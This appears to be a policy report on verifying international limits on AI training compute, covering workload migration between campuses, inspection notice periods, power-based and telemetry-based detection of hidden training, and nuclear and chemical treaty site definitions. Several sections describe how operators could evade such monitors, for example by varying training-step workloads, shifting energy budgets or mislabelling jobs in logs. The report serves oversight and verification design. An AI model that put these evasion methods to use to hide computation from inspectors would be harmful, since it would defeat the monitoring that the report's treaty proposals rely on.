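Meta's experience covers more jobs, since its MAST scheduler handles tens of thousands of training jobs a day and interrupts each about once on average. Over 30 days, roughly 30% of the jobs ran in more than one region. Many of these were probably models that Meta retrains daily, so Meta may have started a new run in a different region rather than moving one partway through. Most jobs were also small. The median GPU job used 16 GPUs, and only 1% used more than 128, though the largest used tens of thousands. Meta's figures show that changing regions is routine for small jobs, but they are weak evidence about the largest runs.

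More recent systems make moving a run more routine. Microsoft built the network between its new AI campuses partly so that it could assign work to any of them as needed. With Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, an operator could add chips at one site and then remove them at another without stopping the run.

### Comparison with inspectors' notice

No AI agreement sets a notice period for inspections yet, so the nearest comparison is nuclear inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours if they are already at the site, according to a US Department of Energy fact sheet (2021). The IAEA says this short-notice access covers any building on a nuclear site. In exceptional circumstances, the notice can be shorter than two hours, according to the Congressional Research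 Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

With 24 hours' notice, an operator needs only about 1.3 Gbit/s to copy the training run's 14-terabyte state. With two hours' notice, and 15 minutes of that set aside for restarting, the operator would need about 18 Gbit/s. A large data center should have that much capacity, so shortening the notice from 24 hours to two would mainly affect small or badly connected sites.

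The interruption also delays the run only slightly. A 75-minute pause is about 0.06% of a 90-day run, and a 31-hour pause is 1.4%.

If a 400 Gbit/s link connects two campuses, inspectors would have to give less than about 15 minutes' notice to arrive before the run could restart at the other campus. Visiting inspectors could hardly manage that, since the trip from the airport alone would take longer. Inspectors could live near the site or leave monitoring equipment there. Otherwise they would have to rely on the traces a run leaves in the building.

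### Finding enough free chips

Even with a fast network, the largest training runs have few sites they could move to. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts of power for its computers. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, only New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has more, with 1,037 megawatts. The third-largest, OpenAI's site in Abilene, has 824 megawatts. A run that filled Colossus 2 could therefore keep its full speed at only one other tracked site, which a competitor uses.

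The operator could get around the limit by continuing the run on fewer chips, but the run would finish later. It could also combine several smaller sites, as Meta does with its buildings, but it would then need fast links between them.

The limit also weakens over time for a run of any given size. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 GPU. In August 2024, the world's largest AI data center had about 80,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), Huawei's site in Horinger, in northern China, now has about 81,000 and uses less than a fifth as much power as Colossus 2. A run that needed the world's largest site two years ago would now fit in a data center that ranks far below the largest.

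Many important runs don't need a site nearly that big. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). It attributes the figure to Anthropic's chief science officer, who published an article about the company's training on December 4 (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that these models include some that advanced the state of the art, and that some used far fewer operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

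If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10^26 operations require

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 13,000 chips.

This assumes a recent chip, 2.5 times as fast as the one in the earlier three-campus example. The run would need about 32,000 of the older chip, roughly an H100. The 13,000 recent chips would fill about 180 of Microsoft's 72-GPU racks and draw 25 megawatts, less than 3% of the power at Colossus 2. Even the Horinger site could probably host the run on less than half of its chips.

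In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN argued that dangerous training might soon be possible on clusters that nobody monitors, which would be a problem for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers most of the models but not necessarily the strongest ones. He guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run would use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. With the same assumptions as above, that would take 193,000 chips and 375 megawatts, which only a small number of sites could provide. His objection is sound, because the number of places a run could move to depends heavily on its size, and Anthropic's statement is consistent with a few runs being far larger than the rest.

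A data center may also have enough chips for a training run but too few free ones. Over the two weeks that Choudhury and colleagues measured, Meta had assigned 98% of its GPU capacity to jobs, so almost none was free. When an important job arrives, MAST, Meta's scheduler, makes room by saving and stopping less important ones. It chooses which jobs to stop in a few milliseconds, and most of the delay comes from waiting for them to shut down.

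A company's priorities therefore matter more than the number of idle chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. In their made-up example, 7% of a company's capacity is idle and 64% goes to research on more capable models. If that company had 200,000 chips, 14,000 would be idle, enough for the 13,000-chip run. Pausing a tenth of the research would free another 12,800.

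Leading developers can afford to do this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The 13,000-chip run takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost around $110 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, or about 1% of Anthropic's spending that quarter.

The free chips also have to be in the same region. MAST starts all parts of a job together and doesn't split them between regions, because that would make training too slow. In 2024, Meta's largest regional pool had about 20,000 GPUs, so a 13,000-chip job would have taken up most of it. The same job would be much easier to place at one of today's largest sites. A small company with one campus might have to rent chips from a cloud provider to move the job at all.

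The number of destinations inspectors have to consider depends on the compute limit they are enforcing. They could start with a short list of very large sites for a limit around 10^27 operations, but would have to include many ordinary AI data centers for a limit of 10^26. McCandlish said that Anthropic now recommends regulating large developers' models from 10^25 operations. A run of that size needs about 1,300 recent chips (18 racks) for 90 days and would fit in a small part of one building.

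## What a building can still show after the workload has left

An inspection perimeter around one building looks pointless if the operator can move a training run out in 20 minutes. By the time inspectors get inside, the chips may be serving customer queries, and the operator can claim that they were never used for anything else. The operator has also had time to delete the checkpoint and edit the logs.

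A run that moves to another building has already used the first one for weeks. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations on 13,000 recent chips draws about 25 megawatts, which adds up to 54 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. If the operator moves the run on day 60, the first building has already used 36 gigawatt-hours, and the chips are still in their racks. Inspectors can therefore learn something about how much computing took place. Finding out what the chips computed is much harder, because most of that evidence is easy to delete.

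| Evidence | How long it lasts | What it can prove about past use | Who holds it | Whether the operator can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and cabling | Months or longer | The most computing the building could have done | Operator | Only by physical work, such as removing racks |
| Power and cooling records | As long as the holder keeps them | When the building was busy, and roughly how busy | Operator, and the utility for electricity | Its own copy, but not the utility's |
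| Scheduler and network logs | Often days to months, depending on settings | Which jobs ran on which chips, and how much data left | Operator | Yes, unless inspectors hold commitments |
| Stored checkpoints | Until someone deletes them | Which model the chips trained | Operator or a storage company | Yes, and deleting them is easy |
| Chip memory | Seconds after a power cut, or until the next job | What the chips were working on at that moment | Operator | Yes, by loading something else |

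No known AI agreement requires operators to keep any of these records. Full copies of network traffic are especially short-lived because they take up a lot of space. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a draft MIRI proposal for monitoring data centers, reports that a US rule required federal civilian agencies at the highest level of logging to keep these copies for only 72 hours, and that the government rescinded the rule in May 2026.

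The utility's meter is useful because the data center's operator doesn't control it. It is less useful if the suspected violator is a government that also controls the utility, and a site that generates its own power may have no outside meter.

### How much computing the chips did

The chips in a building set an upper limit on how much computation it could have done. In the three-campus example, each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, so a building with 10,000 of them can do at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The building could not have exceeded a limit of 2 × 10^26 by itself in that time, wherever the run is now. Inspectors only need to know that nobody removed chips before the count.

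A campus with 40,000 chips could have broken the limit at peak speed, so inspectors would want to know how hard the chips worked. Electricity use is a natural place to look because every operation takes energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a machine's power use as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The overhead includes cooling and idle power. Inspectors can measure the total, but they can't see the separate terms. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and its voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run its declared work unusually efficiently and spend the saved energy on hidden work, and the total will still look normal. The energy record allows at most

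hidden operations = (D × (e_high − e_low) + U) ÷ e_hidden.

D is the number of declared operations, and e_high and e_low are the most and least energy each might take. U is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can take. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 GPUs. Even with a perfect power meter, inspectors could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule designed to evade the meter could still hide at least 0.41 times the capacity. If inspectors can re-run the declared work under known conditions, they learn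 how much energy it should have taken, and the bound falls to 0.059 times the capacity in the best case.

For the 40,000-chip campus over 90 days, the pessimistic bound is 3.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the limit. The best case is 1.8 × 10^25, less than a tenth of the limit. This assumes that results from A100s apply to newer chips and whole campuses. A power record is therefore weak evidence alone, but it could be strong when combined with declared work that inspectors can re-run. Re-running that work requires the operator to have kept the code, data and checkpoints.

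### Telling training from other work

The pattern of power use over time can distinguish training from inference (using a finished model to answer requests), but total energy use can't. In a large training run, thousands of chips switch in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use is less regular when a building runs inference for many users.

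Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a building doing only permitted work would set off about three false alarms a day, so they also tested a method that combines a whole day of readings.

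Of the several ways tested to hide the rhythm, the most effective was to vary the amount of work in each training step, and 13% of runs disguised this way escaped detection for a full day. In a small training test, the disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result. A battery between the chips and the meter could hide the rhythm without slowing the run, but inspectors could place a meter on the battery or between the battery and the chips.

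The method needs at least two readings per second. Hourly totals on an electricity bill can't show a one-second rhythm, so inspectors must have a suitable meter in place before the run starts.

Sensors closer to the chips pick up more detail. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to one H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator mixed a light form of fine-tuning with inference. A second test, for the moment when the chip updates the weights, raised detection to at least 98%.

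The chips' built-in counters are a cheaper source of data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier recognized training with 98.2% accuracy. They then tested 20 families of disguises in rounds, retraining the classifier after each one. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied how the classifier worked and used a disguise missing from its training data. When disguised training ran on several GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. These results assume that the operator can't falsify the counters. Preventing that would require tamper-resistant hardware and a secure connection to the inspectors.

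A monitor can instead learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This approach depends heavily on trustworthy reference recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-disguised training completely and gave no sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings. They would also need recordings from several days, because with a reference from a single session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

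Hausenloy and Li let an AI model interpret the readings. Cankaya describes it as a version of Anthropic's Claude that examines a record of power, chip utilization, memory, clock speeds and temperature. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind its judgment. In a demonstration, it classified workloads as training or inference and estimated model size. Cankaya gives no accuracy figure and lists resistance to deception as an open problem. A commenter on the proposal added that a cheater could hide among false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them.

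Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify workloads from power use if a state was determined to evade classification. The newer results are encouraging, but they come from simulations and from machines with at most eight GPUs. They would justify a closer look at a building but would be weak grounds for accusing a state of a violation.

### Identifying the model

Even a perfect classifier would not identify which model the chips had been training. Kimpson's monitor also flagged a run that discarded every update to the weights, so an alarm shows only that the chips did something the operator hadn't declared, not that they produced a model.

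A checkpoint is much better evidence because it contains the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions an earlier proposal for "training transcripts", in which the operator saves snapshots of the weights during a run. If inspectors also had the code and data, they could repeat the training between two snapshots and compare the results.

The operator controls all of this material, so it can delete a checkpoint or label a secret training job as customer service in the scheduler log. Inspectors can catch careless lies by comparing the log with the power record, since chips that the log lists as idle should not have drawn 25 megawatts. But a careful operator would describe the hidden work as something that uses just as much power.

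Commitments would make it harder for an operator to alter its records later. If the operator hands over a fingerprint of each checkpoint and log as soon as it exists, it can't replace the file without inspectors noticing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes the same for network traffic. Under Cankaya's proposal, an operator that can't produce the data behind a fingerprint fails the check, so deleting the evidence would not help. For checkpoints and logs, however, the fingerprints cover only what the operator chooses to declare, so an undeclared checkpoint would have none.

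### Testing what is in memory now

Inspectors who arrive before the operator has cleared the machines could use a memory challenge. An inspector's device requests randomly chosen pieces of the data that the operator claims a server holds, and times the reply. A correct reply shows that the server can get the data, and a fast one suggests that it stores the data locally.

Reading a server's own memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, according to figures Cankaya collected. Fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds, around ten times as long. The network card between the device and the memory adds a variable delay of only tens to a few hundred nanoseconds, so carefully tuned equipment should still be able to measure the difference. But to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody had yet demonstrated a device on the network that could tell one server's memory from another's.

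An inspection perimeter usually requires knowing only which building holds the data, which should be easier to establish. A round trip through fiber takes light about 10 microseconds for a site one kilometer away and about 1.2 milliseconds for a site 120 kilometers away. A device inside the building would easily detect such a delay, unless the operator had copied the data into the building before the challenge.

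Inspectors can also use challenges to clear the memory of a building's servers. They fill every chip and server with random data that can't be compressed, then ask for random pieces of it. If the answers are correct and arrive quickly, no room is left for a hidden checkpoint. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their solid-state drives.

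Inspectors would have to clear the memory of nearly every chip in the building. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter run would fit on about 100 of them, or 1% of the chips in a 10,000-chip building. Clearing the memory also wouldn't remove copies stored elsewhere or show what the chips held the day before.

### Limits on chips and limits on runs

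A building boundary suits an agreement that limits how many AI chips a site may hold, or that requires declared chips to stay in place. Inspectors could start counting chips today if states let them in, and moving a workload to another site doesn't change the count.

The same boundary could support a limit on the total computing done at a site. Inspectors would need power readings they trust, and the operator would have to preserve enough of its declared work for them to re-run. So far, this combination exists only in proposals and small tests.

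A boundary around one building isn't enough to check compliance with a limit on a particular training run. As in the three-campus example, each site can stay under the limit while the whole run exceeds it, even if every site's records are complete and accurate. To find the violation, inspectors have to show that the sites were used for the same run.

Matching checkpoints at two campuses would show that a workload had moved from one to the other, and a large data transfer between them would be a useful clue. Power use might also fall at the first campus shortly before it rises at the second, unless the operator quickly gave the first campus other work. Inspectors can make these comparisons only if the agreement gives them records from both campuses.

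## How nuclear and other treaties define a site

Inspectors' access to records from two linked campuses may depend on whether an agreement treats the campuses as one site. No known agreement defines a site for AI. Nuclear, chemical and conventional arms treaties all define places that inspectors may enter, and most of their definitions would treat two distant campuses as separate sites. A nuclear accounting area could include both, but the accounting only works for things that are hard to copy.

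### Facilities, sites and other locations

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under it, they report their nuclear material and inspectors check the reports. Many also have an Additional Protocol, based on a model the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. The Protocol defines several types of places, and inspectors have different rights in each.

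A facility is a reactor, a critical facility (a very low-power reactor for experiments), a plant that converts, enriches or reprocesses nuclear material or makes fuel, or a separate storage installation. Any other location is also a facility if people customarily use more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material there. This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is

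effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment².

At 5% enrichment, typical of reactor fuel, 400 kilograms of uranium equal one effective kilogram (400 × 0.05² = 1). The state must give the IAEA design information and regular accounts for each facility, and inspectors visit routinely.

A location outside facilities is a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram of nuclear material or less, such as a university laboratory. The state still reports the material there, so dividing a stock among small laboratories changes how inspectors treat it but doesn't remove it from the accounts. An AI agreement that covered only data centers above a certain number of chips would not account for chips divided among smaller clusters, unless operators also had to report those clusters.

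Article 18.b of the Protocol defines a site as the area that a state marks out around a facility, or around a location outside facilities, in the information it gives the IAEA. The site also includes all co-located installations "for the provision or use of essential services", such as waste-treatment buildings and hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive objects). A closed facility keeps its site until the state declares the facility decommissioned and the IAEA agrees.

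Under the Additional Protocol, the state must describe every building on a site, and inspectors may ask to enter any place there. Before the Protocol, they could mostly visit only agreed points inside declared facilities. Iraq exploited this limit by doing some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting, as Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) recount in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

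Inspectors can also ask to take environmental samples, such as air, water, soil or surface wipes, at any other location in the country. If the state can't provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means.

The site boundary affects how easily inspectors can enter a place, but it doesn't limit what the state has to report. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards apply to nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere (IAEA, 2022), so a state can't exempt uranium by leaving a building outside the site boundary.

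### Who draws the boundary

The state defines the area of each site, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). Within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, it sends a map showing the exact boundary and all buildings, with each building's size and use. It then reports changes by May 15 each year. The guidelines are advice, and only the Protocol is binding.

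Most sites are a single continuous area, but a site can have separate areas, for instance when an installation that provides an essential service stands apart from the rest. Ordinary utilities, such as an electrical substation, are part of the site only if they are co-located. A building next to the site should be included if the site's nuclear activities depend on it, even if most people would not consider it part of the site. The IAEA gives training centers and computing services as examples and adds that ownership should not affect the decision.

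The guidelines illustrate this with an invented country, Ruritania. The map of its nuclear research center shows all 19 numbered support and laboratory buildings, including a cafeteria and a visitor center. Three other buildings were inside the boundary when researchers there studied how to extract uranium from poor ores. Ruritania has since sold them to private companies that do bioengineering and physics research, and has redrawn the boundary to leave them out. It explains the change in an attachment, and the new owners say they are willing to meet the IAEA.

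Ruritania's reason is plausible because the work in the buildings changed along with the owner. But a data-center operator could sell a building to a partner and keep using the chips inside for the same training run. Under the nuclear guidance, that building should stay inside the boundary. Inspectors would need to see contracts or network records to know that the work had continued.

To address boundaries that are too narrow, the Protocol lets the IAEA identify a place outside a site that it thinks might be "functionally related" to the site's activities and ask what happens there. In the guidelines' example, the IAEA asks about a machine-tool factory and two warehouses 2.4 kilometers south of the research center. Ruritania replies 34 days later that inspectors could visit the factory if its owner could cover some of the equipment. The reply doesn't change the boundary, though the state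 can redraw it in a later update.

A functional test suits linked data centers better than a distance test, because a dedicated fiber link is good evidence that two campuses may be working together. But the procedure would have to be much faster, because an operator could move a large training run many times in 34 days and could connect or disconnect two campuses between annual maps.

### What states disputed in 1996 and 1997

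Representatives of 61 states attended the first round of talks on the Protocol in July 1996, according to the IAEA. They worked from a draft by the agency's staff, which Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) reproduce in the second volume of the negotiating history. The draft defined a site as the area that the state had marked out "and as agreed by the Agency", but the final text doesn't contain those quoted words.

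The omission gives the state more control over where the boundary is drawn. The IAEA can ask for an explanation or request access to a place outside the boundary, but the definition no longer requires the agency to agree to the boundary. If an AI agreement used the earlier wording, inspectors could reject a map that left out a linked building.

Much of the recorded argument was about what inspectors could do on each side of the line. Governments already regulated nuclear plants heavily, but the Protocol would also reach private companies that handled no nuclear material. Germany and several other states worried that their constitutions protected such companies from searches. In January 1997, Germany proposed that access to every location, including sites, take constitutional limits into account. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported the idea, while 17 states, including the United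 States, opposed it.

The compromise depended on the type of location. The final text has no constitutional exception for sites or for other places where the state has declared nuclear material. For most places without such material, a state that can't provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. Mexico objected to the same phrase in a related article on private research, saying it was imprecise and might create loopholes. The committee's chairman replied that it implied a very serious effort.

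States also disagreed about what should justify a visit. Japan wanted to allow the new visits only when inspectors had a question or had found an inconsistency in a state's declaration. Rosenthal and colleagues report that other states thought this would defeat the purpose of the Protocol, especially at places that already had nuclear material, as in Iraq. The final text lets inspectors visit any part of a site, on a selective basis, to check that nothing undeclared is there. At most other locations without declared nuclear material, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve, or a reason to take environmental samples.

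The draft also let inspectors already on a site for a routine inspection enter other parts of it without notice. The final Protocol normally requires at least two hours' notice in that situation.

An AI agreement would probably reopen the constitutional argument. The stronger access rule was possible for nuclear sites partly because governments already controlled what happened there. Private companies own most large AI data centers outside China, and few governments closely regulate the workloads they run. These companies could argue that a data center is more like the private factories of 1997 than a reactor. Governments that wanted inspectors to have full access would first need national laws giving themselves the same access.

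### Three places outside the boundary in Syria

A later dispute in Syria shows why it matters whether a place belongs with the site under inspection. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors visited the destroyed building in June 2008 and also wanted to see three other places that were allegedly functionally related to it.

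Syria refused, saying the three places were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. It had a safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA couldn't use the Protocol's procedure for related locations. The agency reported that satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at the three places shortly after it asked for access.

Inspectors finally took samples there in 2024. In 2025, the IAEA reported that samples from one of the places contained many particles of processed natural uranium. The finding supports the original suspicion, but it doesn't prove what each place was for.

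The parties disagreed about function rather than distance, and the evidence of a connection was mostly outside the building that inspectors could enter. The same would be true of a data center that received part of a run from another campus. Uranium particles were still detectable 16 years after the first request, but an operator can delete a checkpoint in minutes. An AI agreement would therefore need to settle the status of linked places before a dispute.

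### Boundaries for accounting

Nuclear inspectors also use a boundary that has little to do with fences. A material balance area is an area in or outside a facility where the operator can measure every transfer of nuclear material in or out and can determine the stock inside when necessary. Material should cross the boundary only at points where someone measures it. At the end of each period, inspectors calculate

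unaccounted material = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium. It receives 200 kilograms, ships 180 and has 517 left at the end:

500 + 200 − 180 − 517 = 3 kilograms unaccounted for.

This doesn't prove theft, because every measurement has some error. If the plant measures each of the four amounts with an independent random error of 0.2%, the combined error is

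√(1.0² + 0.4² + 0.36² + 1.03²) ≈ 1.5 kilograms.

The missing amount is about twice the expected error, so inspectors would want to measure again. A plant ten times as large would have an expected error of 15 kilograms, which is more than the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals and more frequent checks at very large plants.

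The IAEA determines these accounting areas using design information from the state. Under the 1972 model for safeguards agreements, it can combine areas at distinct sites into one if that suits its verification needs. It can also agree to a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without seeing the process.

Both rules are useful precedents for AI. Inspectors could draw one accounting area around several campuses even if each campus remained a separate site for access. They might also be able to account for a secret workload without seeing everything inside it, if they could measure the right quantities at its boundary.

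### Plant sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines industrial sites in three levels. A unit is the equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained area or building with one or more units. A plant site is the "local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control. It includes shared offices, laboratories, repair shops and warehouses.

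The nuclear and chemical definitions both include supporting buildings. Under the IAEA's guidance, ownership shouldn't affect where a nuclear site ends, but a chemical plant site ends where another organization's operations begin. In an industrial park with one fence and three independent operators, each operator can have its own plant site. The chemical definition makes clear who is responsible for each building, but it also lets companies split a site by reorganizing.

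The extent of a plant site can determine whether inspectors come. For some widely used chemicals, listed in Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year. A plant site becomes open to routine inspection if its declared plants produce more than 200 tonnes a year in total. Two plants that make 120 tonnes each would exceed that limit if they belonged to one plant site, but not if they were in different cities. Similarly, an operator could stay under a per-campus limit on computing by splitting its hardware among several campuses.

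Challenge inspections under the convention use a different boundary, which the accusing state proposes. This requested perimeter must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state can propose an alternative, but it must contain the whole requested area. If the two sides still can't agree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the alternative perimeter, the alternative becomes final. Meanwhile, inspectors can watch vehicles leaving the site.

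This procedure solves one problem with the nuclear map, because the inspected state can't draw the perimeter to exclude a suspicious building. But it is slow, since the state has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside. The state could copy the checkpoint from a trillion-parameter training run off site in 31 hours even over a 1 Gbit/s connection, and watching vehicles would not reveal the transfer.

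### Areas with a maximum size

Two other treaties limit both the area of an inspection and the distance across it. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other weapons. Besides visiting declared military sites, a state could request a challenge inspection in a specified area of up to 65 square kilometers, with no two points more than 16 kilometers apart. The other state could refuse but then had to offer reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. Russia left the treaty in November 2023, and the NATO members then suspended their participation.

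The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, allows an on-site inspection to cover one continuous area of up to 1,000 square kilometers, with no two points more than 50 kilometers apart. The state that requests the inspection proposes the boundary on a map. The area is large because earthquake sensors can locate an underground explosion only approximately, so inspectors have to search for the exact place.

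The length limit keeps inspectors within one district. Without it, a state could request a strip 1,127 kilometers (700 miles) long and about 890 meters wide, which would cover 1,000 square kilometers and could connect two campuses at opposite ends.

Area limits are easy to check on a map, and they don't depend on who owns or uses a building. They would suit a search for a hidden data center when inspectors knew only roughly where it was. But in a place with many data centers, they would cover far too much. A 1,000-square-kilometer area in northern Virginia could include more than a hundred data centers, most of them unconnected to the suspected run.

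### Two campuses and a shared storage site

Suppose a company has a north campus and a south campus 700 miles apart in the same country. Each has 40,000 AI chips, the same size and speed as the campuses in the earlier example. A storage site 2 kilometers from the north campus stores training data and checkpoints for both campuses. It has no AI chips, and another company runs it. Dedicated fiber connects all three places.

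Each campus performs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the campuses train one model together, the run uses about 2.5 × 10^26 operations and exceeds a limit of 2 × 10^26. The table applies each definition to this case, replacing nuclear material or chemicals with AI chips and starting from the north campus.

| Boundary | Storage site, 2 km away | South campus, 700 miles away | Who sets the boundary |
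|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear facility | Outside | Separate facility | The agreement, through its list and thresholds |
| Nuclear site | Probably inside, as an essential service | Separate site | The inspected state |
| Material balance area | Can be inside | Can be inside | The IAEA |
| Chemical plant site | Outside, because another company runs it | Separate plant site | The inspected state, following the treaty definition |
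| Chemical challenge perimeter | Inside if the request includes it | Outside | The accusing state, then negotiation |
| CFE specified area | Can be inside | Outside | The requesting state |
| Test-ban inspection area | Can be inside | Outside | The requesting state proposes it |

An agreement has to specify what it counts, because that determines whether the storage site is a facility. A separate store for nuclear material is a facility in its own right. If an AI agreement counted only chips, there would be nothing to count at the storage site, even though its checkpoints might be the best evidence of the run. Inspectors would then have to rely on the nuclear rule for essential services or ask about the site as a related location. If the agreement also covered stored models, the site would be a facility of its own.

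Inspectors could reach the south campus more easily than the table might suggest, because it has enough chips to be a site in its own right and they could visit it under the same rules as the north campus. But the site definitions give no reason to add the two campuses together.

One accounting area around both campuses would solve this for chips. If the campuses start with 80,000 chips, receive 2,000, send 500 away for repair and have 81,500 at the end, the balance is

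80,000 + 2,000 − 500 − 81,500 = 0.

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them exactly. Moving a chip between the two campuses doesn't change the total, as long as inspectors prevent the operator from showing them the same chip twice.

The area would also help with compute accounting. Inspectors would add up the unexplained chip-hours at both campuses, which would make it harder to hide a forbidden run by dividing it between them.

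The nuclear method fails for model weights and other data. When a plant ships a kilogram of uranium, it has a kilogram less, and the receiving plant has a kilogram more. A campus that sends a checkpoint still has the original. If inspectors recorded the transfer as a decrease of one checkpoint, the balance at the north campus would be

1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1.

They could correct this by recording each new copy as an increase before it leaves. The accounts would then balance, but only if the operator reported every copy. If it secretly copied the checkpoint and sent it to an undeclared data center, inspectors would record no increase and no decrease:

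1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0.

Inspectors can detect an unrecorded shipment of uranium by carefully measuring the remaining stock. Copying a model checkpoint leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would have to detect the copy as it crosses the boundary or find it at its destination.

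## Defining an AI site by chips, bandwidth or operator

Lawmakers can define an AI site by its computers and the connections between them rather than by land. The US government wrote two such definitions, in 2023 and 2024, to decide which computers companies had to report. Neither is in force, and neither gave foreign inspectors a right to enter. MIRI has proposed a much stricter definition for an international agreement with inspections. MIRI tightened its definition in April 2026, after finding that an operator could train a large model on many groups of chips that were each too small to meet the definition.

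### Two US reporting rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order covered clusters that met three conditions (Federal Register, 2023). The machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected directly or through other machines by data-center networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and together capable of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

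An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The order did not specify a number format, so its threshold equals roughly 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version in September 2024. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) dropped the co-location condition, raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s and kept the figure of 10^20. It also counted peak speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers quote for calculations that skip zeros. Companies would have had to report every quarter on clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months, and then answer the department's questions within 30 days.

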